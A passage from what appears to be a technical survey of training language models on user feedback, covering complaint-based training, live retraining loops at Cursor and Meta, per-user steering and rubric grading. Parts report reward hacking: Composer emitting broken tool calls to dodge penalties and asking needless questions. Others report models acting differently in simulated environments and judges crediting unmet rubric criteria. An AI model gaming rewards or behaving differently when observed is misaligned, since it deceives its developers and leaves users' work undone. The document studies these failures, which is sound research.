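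Copying ChatGPT's answers does not explain the gains, because fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the same answers with ordinary SFT lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Choosing conversations that contain feedback helped. When Qwen3-8B was trained instead on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, it scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval rather than 51.9, and its score on the hard prompts fell to 13.4.

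### The dispute over whether replies help

Liu and colleagues are the main sceptics. In their training experiments, using complaints improved results on MT-Bench but worsened them on WildBench. They also had GPT-4o-mini answer requests from LMSYS twice, once given only the request and once given the original answer and the complaint as well. A reward model then picked the better answer. Given only the request, it chose the answer informed by the complaint 19% of the time, which is not surprising, since it lacked the complaint's information about what the user wanted. But even when given the complaint, it chose that answer only 48% of the time.

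Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the judges are at fault. They found the same pattern in their own data, where revisions made with feedback fixed more of the problems but a strong model often preferred those made without it. They then looked only at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so each comparison had a right answer.

| Responses | Who revised them | Cases | Judge chose the fixed response |
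|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately corrupted | larger model | 205 | 54.6% |
| Deliberately corrupted | smaller model | 574 | 80.9% |
| From real conversations | larger model | 215 | 34% |
| From real conversations | smaller model | 274 | 54% |

The judge picked the right response in 34% of cases, but it could also declare a tie, so some of the other 66% may be ties rather than wrong choices. The real conversations are weaker evidence because the model that decided which responses had been fixed was unreliable on them. The corrupted responses don't have this problem, and on those the judge missed nearly half of the larger model's genuine corrections.

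Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this happens because a model has trouble recognising a correction it could not have made itself. They tested this by having the larger model judge the smaller model's revisions. The larger model chose the corrected response 87.7% of the time for problems it could solve unaided, and 72.2% of the time for problems it had solved only with feedback. If they are right, a model is least likely to notice the value of the feedback that teaches a similar model the most. Judges also favoured improvements in style, which were more common in revisions made without feedback.

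This is a good answer to Liu and colleagues' comparison of rewritten answers, but a weaker one to their training results. WildBench uses new questions, so there is no user complaint for the judge to overlook. Overlooked complaints can therefore hardly explain why Mistral-7B did so much worse on WildBench after training on answers that took complaints into account. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they tested only revisions, and a reply that helps improve the response it criticises can still be a bad guide to answering the next request.

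### Sorting the parts of a reply

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIFT, a method based on that distinction and built on self-distillation. A language model splits each user's reply into separate points and checks each point against the original request.

- **Fix:** every fully satisfactory response would have to meet this point, such as a correction of a false statement.
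- **Spec:** the point is compatible with the request, but a response could be fully satisfactory without it.
- **Null:** the point gives no reliable direction, for example because it is vague, contradicts the request or asks for something else.

Both parts of "Shorter, and don't apologise" are specs, because the tenant hadn't asked for either in the first request and another tenant might be happy with a long, polite email. If the tenant had first asked for at most 100 words and draft A had been 200, "Shorter" would be a fix.

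Fixes change the model's default behaviour. Training uses the self-distillation described above, but the hindsight policy is given only the fixes. A second KL term keeps the model close to its original probabilities, so that correcting a false statement doesn't also change the tone.

Specs are used to train a separate component that reads the request and the model's finished draft. It outputs either "KEEP", which leaves the draft unchanged, or "APPLY" with a short instruction for one revision. Because it doesn't see the user's reply, it has to use past cases to learn when people are likely to want such a change. Nulls don't lead to an update.

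Of the points extracted from real conversations for Qwen3-8B, 19.4% were fixes, 42.9% were specs and 37.7% were nulls. By this count, only the fixes, about a fifth of the points, should change how the model treats all users.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on MemoryBench, where a simulated user comments on the model's answers and the test uses new requests.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
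|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| SFT | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Self-distillation on whole replies | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, fixes only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Sending fixes and specs through the same update lowered Ministral3-14B's score from 53.2 to 51.1, which supports keeping them separate. Teaching the second component when to leave a draft unchanged matters just as much. Without the "KEEP" examples, Ministral3-14B's score on IFEval fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, presumably because needless revisions broke instructions that the first draft had followed.

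The gains were smaller with real feedback. After training on 15,000 examples from the WildReward data, Ministral3-14B improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but by only about one point on held-out requests from the same source. Li and colleagues had another model check whether each task's first reply was relevant, diagnosed a problem, and was specific enough to act on. In this check, 97.0% of the simulated replies met all three conditions, compared with 50.4% of the real ones. Experiments with simulated users, including those on feedback-conditional policies, therefore probably overstate how well any method that learns from replies would work with real users.

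### Adapting to one user

Someone who makes an optional request may want it met every time. If so, a model that serves only that person can learn to do it by default.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with self-distillation on single simulated users. One user liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. Qwen3-4B's summaries beat the untrained model's more than 85% of the time after 50 replies, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste after 250 replies, the model soon adapted. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences, such as avoiding emoji and leaving out empty praise, across 1,500 replies without losing the earlier ones.

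A model simulated each user, and another model call judged the results on style, with instructions to ignore factual accuracy, so the tests can't show whether the answers stayed correct. When the researchers gave the untrained model a written description of the user's taste, it did about as well as the trained one. Training is therefore more useful when nobody has put the preference into words. It also requires separate weights for each user, or at least a separate set of added weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a persistent user could steer such a model towards unsafe behaviour, because the method has no way to separate harmless corrections from manipulative ones.

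Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, leave the weights alone. As a network processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. UPSHIFT records the hidden states of the first response in a conversation and of a response written after the user's feedback. The difference between them reflects how the feedback changed the response. Averaging over a user's *S* conversations gives a steering vector:

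v = (1/S) × Σ (h_after − h_first)

When the same user makes a new request, the software adds αv to the hidden states at one layer while the model writes, where α sets the strength. One conversation's difference may be mostly about landlords and another's about pasta, but if the user asked for something shorter in both, averaging the differences should preserve that request and cancel much of the rest.

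The researchers built 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles and had each hold 60 conversations with the model. They then tested the vectors on ten new topics per user, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro choosing between answers based on the user's profile. The best setting raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

Much of this gain may not be specific to the individual user. For five of the users, Wang and colleagues also tried vectors taken from other users. The user's own vector did better in every setting, but only by 32 to 72 points on Qwen3-8B, or a win rate of 55% to 60%. Anyone's vector helped, probably because most simulated users asked for similar improvements. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it did much worse, so its direction carries information about what users wanted.

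A steering vector takes up little space and adds nothing to the prompt, but it only works in the exact model that produced it, so updating the model may require recomputing every user's vector. It also reinforces whatever the user keeps asking for, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be flattery or unwarranted confidence. A single vector can't apply different preferences to different tasks, so a tenant who likes curt emails to the landlord may also get curt condolence letters.

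## Retraining on live traffic

A company can run any of these methods once, on a log it has already collected. If it then releases the improved model, users react to that model's answers, and their reactions become data for another round. Each round has five steps.

1. The company serves one version of the model to users.
2. Software records requests, responses and reactions, and turns the reactions into labels or rewards.
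3. The company trains a new version on these data.
4. It tests the new version on benchmarks and held-out conversations.
5. It releases the new version, often to a random sample of users first, and starts again.

The speed of the loop matters most when users supply the reward directly, because the developer then has to release each new policy to get on-policy data. A developer with a reward model can instead generate responses from the newest policy and score them immediately.

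Three systems whose makers have described their loops run at very different speeds.

| System | What it does | Time per round | How users' reactions enter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | suggests the next edit as a programmer types | 1.5 to 2 hours | as the reward |
| Cursor Composer | writes and edits code on request | about 5 hours | as the reward |
| Meta's CharacterFlywheel | plays invented characters in chat | about a month | mainly in choosing responses to imitate |

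### Cursor Tab's reward

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and can show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and most suggestions get a clear reaction within seconds. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

GitHub's Copilot, a rival tool, seems to have used a separate filter for this. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, an outside programmer found in 2022 that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%.

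Cursor built the decision into the reward instead. Suppose the developers want a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At *p* = 0.4 the expected reward is 0.15, so showing the suggestion is better than showing nothing. At *p* = 0.1 it is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. For any other threshold τ, rewards of 1 − τ and −τ have the same effect. The model never has to output *p*, because policy-gradient training needs only the rewards. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest something there.

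The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came mostly from leaving out bad suggestions. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30, while the number they rejected would fall from 70 to about 49.

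### Acceptance rates and useful code

Acceptance is a convenient reward, but some suggestions are easy to accept because they do little. GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with Copilot. Its article *The road to better completions* explains that the company came to see this as a mistake, because maximising acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions.

In a hypothetical case, users accept a closing bracket 90% of the time and a 300-character function 30% of the time. The simple version of Tab's reward averages 0.65 for the bracket and 0.05 for the function, even though the bracket saves only one keystroke. A reward that counted accepted characters would average 0.9 for the bracket and 90 for the function.

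GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code, along with several other metrics, and releases a model only if it does significantly better in A/B tests. The latest model described in the post raised the number of accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. It also responded 35% faster, which may explain part of both gains.

Favouring longer text can encourage padding. An early version of GitHub's model, trained with reinforcement learning, produced long completions padded with comments, so the company had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments. Measuring what users keep should discourage padding if they delete it, but the developer has to wait to see what they keep.

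### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer works on whole requests, so users' reactions are slower and harder to interpret than a press of the Tab key. Each round of training uses billions of tokens from interactions with the current version. Before releasing the next version, Cursor runs automated tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that the model hasn't become worse at anything important.

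Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 trained in this way.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The first two changes are modest, and the faster responses may have contributed to them.

Cursor also found two cases of reward hacking. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. The training software originally discarded examples with broken calls, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This probably happened because failed attempts with working calls received a negative reward, which made working calls less likely on similar tasks, while broken calls weren't penalized. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

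The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a response that only asked a question could not lose reward for bad code. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. Asking then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a good edit is below 50%, even if the request is clear. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but this is meant to keep the model quiet when it is unsure. A Composer user has asked for work, and a needless question delays it.

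Because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and Composer's editing rate fell steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it. Frequent retraining makes such monitoring essential, because comparing each version only with the one before can miss a slow decline. If each checkpoint made 1% fewer edits than the last and Cursor released one every five hours, the editing rate would halve in about two weeks.

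Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with, because real users want their work done. The second claim is true only if users' annoyance affects the reward. In both of these cases, the reward left out something users would have minded, and the engineers had to find the omission.

### Why Composer also needs simulated training

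Composer learns in simulated programming environments before it trains on live traffic. Live data is appealing because a simulated user is much harder to build than a simulated computer. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, adds that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use in production.

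But simulation lets the developer run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, which is how GRPO estimates the expected score. A live request normally gets one attempt, and if it fails, the developer can't tell from that alone whether the task was hard or the model did unusually badly. The reward is therefore noisy, so each update needs a large batch. Cassano says keeping this training fully on-policy also leaves the training computers idle for long periods, because they must wait for users' reactions to the latest version.

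Failures also do more harm with real users than in simulation, because they waste a customer's time rather than just some computing. If the model is poor, people stop using it and the feedback stops. Cassano concludes that live training can improve a good model but can't create one from scratch.

The main changes from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 that *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes also came from simulation. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and added written feedback to the rewards, for example by suggesting a better tool after an incorrect call. SpaceX has since acquired the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in November that Cursor had become Grok Build.

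### Feedback on long tasks

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect the wait to grow as agents work in the background for hours before the user returns. They think the feedback will become rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Longer tasks conflict with a fast retraining loop. If a task takes eight hours and a new checkpoint comes out every five, at least one newer version will have replaced the model before the user judges its work. Cassano says Cursor has been shortening its loop to make training more stable but will have to lengthen it as tasks get longer. A developer who keeps the loop short and trains on whatever feedback has arrived will also give too much weight to short tasks, because the long ones are still running.

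Even when the feedback arrives, it covers a long series of actions. If an agent reads 20 files, runs ten commands and makes one bad change, a thumbs-down at the end doesn't identify the mistake. One remedy is to have a model judge each action by what happened next, such as an error message or a passing test. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenClaw-RL* by adding the average of several such judgements to the reward for the final outcome. After 250 training steps, an agent that solved mathematics problems with software tools scored 0.25 with the added judgements and 0.19 without them. An agent that operated a computer through its screen scored 0.33 with them and 0.31 without, but it was tested on the tasks it had trained on. The developer also has to run another model throughout training to make the judgements.

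Delay can also distort feedback within a single conversation. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's characters often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, then gave one to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored long answers above questions. Neither this reward nor Composer's gave a question credit for the answer it made possible, so this one would have encouraged too few questions, while Composer's encouraged too many.

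### CharacterFlywheel's monthly loop

Meta used a slower loop with more stages. It built 15 versions of the model behind its chat characters, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between then and April 2025. Nie and colleagues state that the goal was to increase user engagement, and they measured success by whether people used the characters more.

Each round after the launch began with far more conversations than the team could use, so it reduced them in several steps.

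1. Filters remove unsafe conversations and those with identifying details.
2. A model converts each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and software removes prompts that are too similar.
3. Sampling rules adjust the mix. At least 10% of the examples must come from the first turn of a conversation, and no character may supply more than 3%, however popular it is.
4. Annotators compare responses, rewrite poor ones, and mark needless refusals and stock phrases. Some judge logged conversations, while others chat with the characters themselves.
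5. The team trains reward models on the comparisons, and separate classifiers on users' behaviour.

Training then used most of the methods covered so far. The team started from Llama 3.1 70B and fine-tuned it on a mixture that included the best responses found by rejection sampling. The candidates came from several models, including some with 405 billion weights that Meta considered too slow to serve to users. The team then ran a small round of DPO, mainly for urgent fixes to safety and style. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which focused on engagement. The team first used a version of DPO that generates new pairs during training, then switched to GRPO after an A/B test showed 1.52% more engagement breadth with GRPO.

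The classifiers of user behaviour predicted five signals: continuing the conversation, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. Only the predictions of continuation and thumbs-up were reliable enough to help select training examples, and the team didn't use either as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. One reason was the bias against clarifying questions. Another was that users tended to give a thumbs-up as they said goodbye, much as they gave hearts in Meta's other experiment. The classifiers could also base a response's score on the type of conversation or how happy the user had seemed earlier, rather than on the response itself.

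Choosing prompts for reinforcement learning caused a similar problem. To find prompts the model handled badly, the team first looked for those with the lowest average reward. But longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality, so this method selected four times as many romantic and other role-play prompts as it should have. The team switched to prompts where the scores of the model's responses varied widely. This measure depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, which are the only differences a Bradley–Terry model is trained to get right.

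### What the A/B tests measured

For each release, Meta typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one for a week. It reported engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the week, such as days, in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose 50 people send 40 messages each, so depth is 40. If a new version attracts 10 more people who send 10 messages each, depth falls to 35, although nobody has become less active.

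Seven of the eight releases after launch increased both breadth and depth. Version 14 raised breadth the most, by 8.8%, and raised depth by 11.2%. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. The largest rise in depth for any version was 19.4%.

Some of this came from new image features rather than better training on feedback. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model. Version 10 let the characters send images without being asked, which was the main reason for a further 2.1% increase. Nie and colleagues also caution that changes to the model don't explain all of the growth in engagement over the period.

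Needless refusals on user traffic also fell, from over 20% of responses to under 5%. But the last version before the launch was worse than Llama 3.1 70B at mathematics and programming, scoring 50.5% against 68.0% on the MATH benchmark and 66.6% against 86.0% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. That may be acceptable in a chat character, but a general assistant trained for engagement could lose abilities its users need.

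### The failure of version 12

In the A/B test of version 12, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%, even though the reward model had scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic. For successful versions, that figure was usually between 50% and 65%. An influx of casual users probably doesn't explain the drop in depth, because breadth hardly changed.

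There was a warning sign before release, when the reward model scored version 12's responses higher only 43.7% of the time on conversations from Meta's internal testers. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had led the policy to produce kinds of responses that the reward model scored unreliably, the same over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in the laboratory.

The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning sign, and it aims for a win rate of about 60% and tries to stay below 65%. It followed this rule for the next three versions, and engagement rose again. But only one of the eight releases failed, so the evidence for a 65% limit is weak, and another product might need a different limit.

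Version 12 also used far more emoji than earlier versions, but so did version 11, which did very well. Emoji alone can't explain the failure. In a separate experiment, the team removed all emoji from the text the reward model read, so it couldn't reward them. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. In a live loop, one version's responses become part of the next version's training prompts, so its habits can spread in the same way.

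### What goes out of date

The responses, the prompts and the reward model can all become stale in a deployment loop. Cursor's fast releases are mainly meant to keep the responses fresh. Meta's reinforcement learning generated new responses during training, so the responses were always recent, but the preceding conversations came from logs.

Meta tested whether the age of those conversations mattered by training the same starting model once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Recent conversations contain the latest model's habits, which training can then correct, but they also reflect what users currently want to talk about, and the test doesn't separate these two effects.

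Reward models also became outdated quickly. One that Meta trained on comparisons collected up to 23 September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of the logged conversations in that month's batch, but on 57.2% in October's batch. On conversations that annotators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about chance. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch without much loss on older ones.

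*AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, before the user types anything. A separate model predicts how likely a user is to click each suggestion. Every day, Taobao retrains this click model on the latest logs, then uses its predictions as part of the reward for further reinforcement learning. The rest of the reward covers similarity to reference searches, length, formatting and repetition.

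In a ten-day A/B test, daily updates to the language model consistently increased the click-through rate. This is evidence that frequent retraining can help, but shoppers' interests may change faster than what people want from an email or code. The reward also measures clicks, so it has the same weakness as Copilot's acceptance rate.

### OpenClaw-RL and personal agents

A loop can also serve a few people, or just one. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a person's own computer and uses a language model to carry out tasks. OpenClaw-RL trains that model while the person uses it. Four parts run independently, so the user never has to wait for training:

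- the agent on the user's device, which sends requests and receives responses;
- a server that runs the current model;
- a judge, which reads each response and what happened next;
- a trainer, which updates the weights and sends them to the server.

The agent is on the user's device, but the model and the training are on a server, so the interaction data leave the device.

The user's next message can supply two kinds of training signal, a score and a hint. The judge first rates the response several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0), and the majority score becomes the reward. If the message also contains a usable correction, the judge rewrites it as a short hint. For example, "Thanks, looks good" yields only a score, while "you should have checked the file first" yields both.

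OpenClaw-RL uses the hint much as Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation uses the user's reply. Its main loss adds the resulting self-distillation term to an ordinary reinforcement-learning term based on the score.

Bad hints can make training unstable, so OpenClaw-RL has two safeguards. When the judge offers several hints, the software compares the model's most probable tokens with and without each hint, and picks the hint that leaves the most tokens in common. It also caps the size of each token's log-probability difference. For the unwanted comma after "YES", the difference was −3.00, and the cap used for personal agents would change it to −1.

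Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users who worked on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework answers without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments for pupils. None stated a preference in the opening message. The table gives the average number of sessions before the model's first response met the user's preference three sessions in a row. Mem0 and Cognee store information from past sessions and do not change the model's weights.

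| Method | One model for all three users | Separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints worked much better than using either alone. But when each user had a separate model, training was practically no faster than storing notes. It was clearly faster only when the three users shared a model. Their preferences were compatible because each applied to a different job, so the model could tell from the request whether to be plain, detailed or warm. If two people wanted opposite styles for the same job, the model couldn't tell from the request which style to use.

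The tests measured simple features of style, such as length and formatting, and the simulated users complained whenever a response missed their preference. Real users often say nothing, so adapting to them would probably take longer.

### Learning without changing the weights

The close result for the memory systems raises the question of whether a deployed model needs retraining at all. *Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, argues that a system that receives a reward signal after release should keep learning from it, because otherwise it will keep missing possible improvements. *Learning on the Job* (2026) agrees that agents waste most of their feedback, but proposes keeping the weights fixed. Changing them requires training equipment and new quality and safety tests after every update, and it risks making the model forget other skills.

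The proposed system turns feedback on each task into short written lessons, stores them, and retrieves the relevant ones for later tasks. When the agent was told only whether it got each task right, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent with a fixed set of documents. When it also received corrections, its success rate rose to 2.6 times the comparison agent's, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the comparison agent never solved.

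Developers can also inspect or delete a written lesson, which they can't easily do with a change spread across billions of weights. But lessons take up space in the prompt, and each one helps only when the software retrieves it for the right task. A company might therefore store one customer's preference for brief emails as a lesson, and retrain the model only to fix faults that appear across many users' conversations.

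## Using conversations as prompts, grading criteria and simulated users

When a click or complaint serves as the reward, careless, unfair or missing reactions affect what the model learns. A developer who doesn't trust users' reactions enough to use them as rewards can still use their conversations. Users' requests can serve as training prompts, recurring complaints can become criteria for grading answers, and whole conversations can train a second model to simulate users.

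### Users' requests with automatic scores

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI combined customers' prompts with annotators' judgements. A language model can now replace the annotators, as in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which uses 130,000 requests from WildChat.

1. Four small models answer each request, some better than others. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, reads their answers and lists the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100.
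2. The model in training writes two responses to the request.
3. The larger model scores each response from 0 to 100 on every question. It does this 25 times, and the software averages the scores. Where a program can check the answer exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, its result (0 or 100) is averaged in too.
4. The weighted average over all the questions is the response's score. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question, and DPO trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring response.

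For the tenant's first request, the checklist questions might be whether the email mentions the broken heating and whether it asks for a repair. Draft A would pass both. The request doesn't mention apologies, so the fault that annoyed the tenant doesn't lower draft A's score. If the prompt also includes draft A and the complaint, the checklist can cover both of the tenant's wishes. These weights and scores are invented.

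| Question | Weight | Email with an apology | Email without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it free of apologies? | 100 | 20 | 95 |
| Is it shorter than draft A? | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| Does it address the request directly, in a suitable tone? | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Weighted average | | 66 | 93 |

The researchers added a question like the last one to every checklist because, in early experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself.

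Training Qwen2.5 7B this way raised its score on InFoBench, a test of requests with several requirements, from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 76.1%, so the gain came from the checklist's specific questions and not just from using a larger model as judge. Training with a conventional reward model still gave much better results on AlpacaEval.

This method works for any request, including the many that users never react to, and it can score fresh responses from the current policy. But the judge's errors now matter as much as users' errors did before. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that better criteria raised the reward on WildChat prompts by up to 160% for one model. A higher training reward is weak evidence by itself, but the trained models also improved on two outside benchmarks.

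In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such a gain is real. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, a set of weighted criteria. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had newly counted as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

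A better judge didn't fix problems in the grading criteria. After a model was trained on the medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models applied the rubric and rated its answers above the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they rated the original model's answers higher on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

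Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight went to rewarding answers for including something, and only 8.6% to penalising errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than foreseeing all the ways it could go wrong. Users' complaints could help, because a complaint such as "don't apologise" can be turned into the kind of penalty these rubrics mostly lacked.

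### Turning complaints into criteria

The most detailed work on deriving criteria from real feedback concerns medical notes. Several companies sell software that drafts a note from the audio of a doctor's appointment, and doctors can rate the draft and comment on it. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi et al., 2025) used about 22,000 appointments with comments and star ratings from one such company, Abridge.

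A language model read the comments in batches and proposed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the note gives a follow-up plan for each problem. The researchers merged near-duplicates and dropped questions that didn't apply to every appointment. They then tested whether a judge could enforce each remaining question. A model rewrote ten good notes to violate the criterion, and the question survived only if the judge caught at least 70% of the violations. Finally, a search chose the set of *k* questions with the highest value of

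αC + (1 − α)D − λk

where *C* is the share of comments that the questions cover, *D* measures how little they overlap, and λ penalises long checklists.

Zhou and colleagues compared the resulting 25-question checklist with ten questions that a model had written without seeing any feedback. In 109 pairs of notes that experts had compared, the preferred note scored significantly higher on the feedback checklist but not on the other one. The feedback checklist also predicted star ratings with 70% accuracy, against 62% for the other. However, that prediction was based on which questions each doctor's comment touched on rather than the note's score, so it doesn't show that the checklist can predict the rating of a note without a comment. The feedback checklist may also have done better partly because it had more than twice as many questions.

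Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) object in *Objectify, Don't Delete* that the filtering removes some of the most common complaints. At Suki, a rival company, many doctors complained that material was in the wrong section of the note. A judge struggles with such complaints because each one combines several questions. Among unsatisfied users, 14.3% made compound complaints of this kind, about as many as made simple ones.

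The researchers tested the complaint "Content is in the wrong section of the note" on 40 reference notes, moving sentences into the wrong section to create 126 faulty versions. Given only that complaint, the judge found the moved sentence every time but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. The researchers then split the complaint into narrower questions, such as whether a sentence in the patient's history contains a treatment plan. With these questions, the judge found 109 of the 126 moved sentences, and each question led it to flag between 2% and 26% of the unaltered notes.

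Part of that improvement came from more careful instructions. When both versions had equally careful instructions, the share of faults found minus the share of false alarms was 0.81 for the narrow questions and 0.62 for the broad one. The broad question worked better for deciding whether a note contained any misplaced material. Narrow questions are more useful for identifying which fault occurred, which a developer needs to know to correct it.

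Across 1,446 real notes, those with more detected faults tended to get lower ratings from doctors, but the correlation was weak (−0.15). When a doctor's comment named a type of fault, the judge for that type generally found no more of it than usual. Criteria drawn from real complaints can therefore still miss what bothered a particular person.

Both studies used their criteria only to evaluate notes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tried training on criteria derived from written feedback, with a strong model in place of the human expert. The strong model assessed responses from the model being trained and wrote a rubric based on those assessments. A weaker model then used the rubric to score responses, and the scores served as the reward. With about 3,000 expert assessments, this method closed up to 35% of the performance gap to a strong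 baseline that used roughly 50 times as many. Revising the rubric more than once added little.

Similar criteria exist for coding agents. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) used models to compare successful and unsuccessful sessions, some with real users, and experts to refine the differences into 24 features. These include skipped tests, risky actions without permission, and signs of frustration in the user's next message.

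The tenant's "Shorter, and don't apologise" also combines two complaints. A developer might split it into "Does the email apologise for something that isn't the sender's fault?" and "Could any sentence be cut without losing information the landlord needs?" The second question would also catch the offer to talk at any time, which the tenant deleted from draft B. One tenant's complaint wouldn't justify adding either question, but the same complaint from hundreds of people might. Requiring many similar complaints protects the model from a single unfair or malicious reaction, and developers can read and correct the criteria before training. However, it also filters out unusual complaints, even when they are right.

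### Practising with a simulated user

A logged conversation can't continue with a new model, because the user's recorded replies respond to what the old model wrote. A simulated user can reply to whatever the new model writes, so developers can train the model on whole conversations as often as they like without taking up real people's time.

The simplest simulator is an ordinary assistant instructed to act like a user, but such simulators tend to be more cooperative and clearer than real users. *Flipping the Dialogue* instead fine-tunes a model on the user's side of real conversations. From the landlord record, the simulator would learn to write the request and then, after reading draft A, to reply "Shorter, and don't apologise".

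*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compares the two kinds of user simulator by training the same 3-billion-weight assistant against each. Two AI judges supplied the reward in both cases. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better response at every turn, for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Share of choices won |
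|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with simulator based on logs, against untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with simulator based on logs, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's training scores but did not make it more helpful to real people. The two trained assistants scored almost the same when that simulator was the conversation partner (88.5 and 88.7 out of 100), but scored 72.9 and 82.5 with the simulator based on logs. A larger model made a better simulator only when it was trained on logs, presumably because greater fluency doesn't make a role-playing model behave more like a person.

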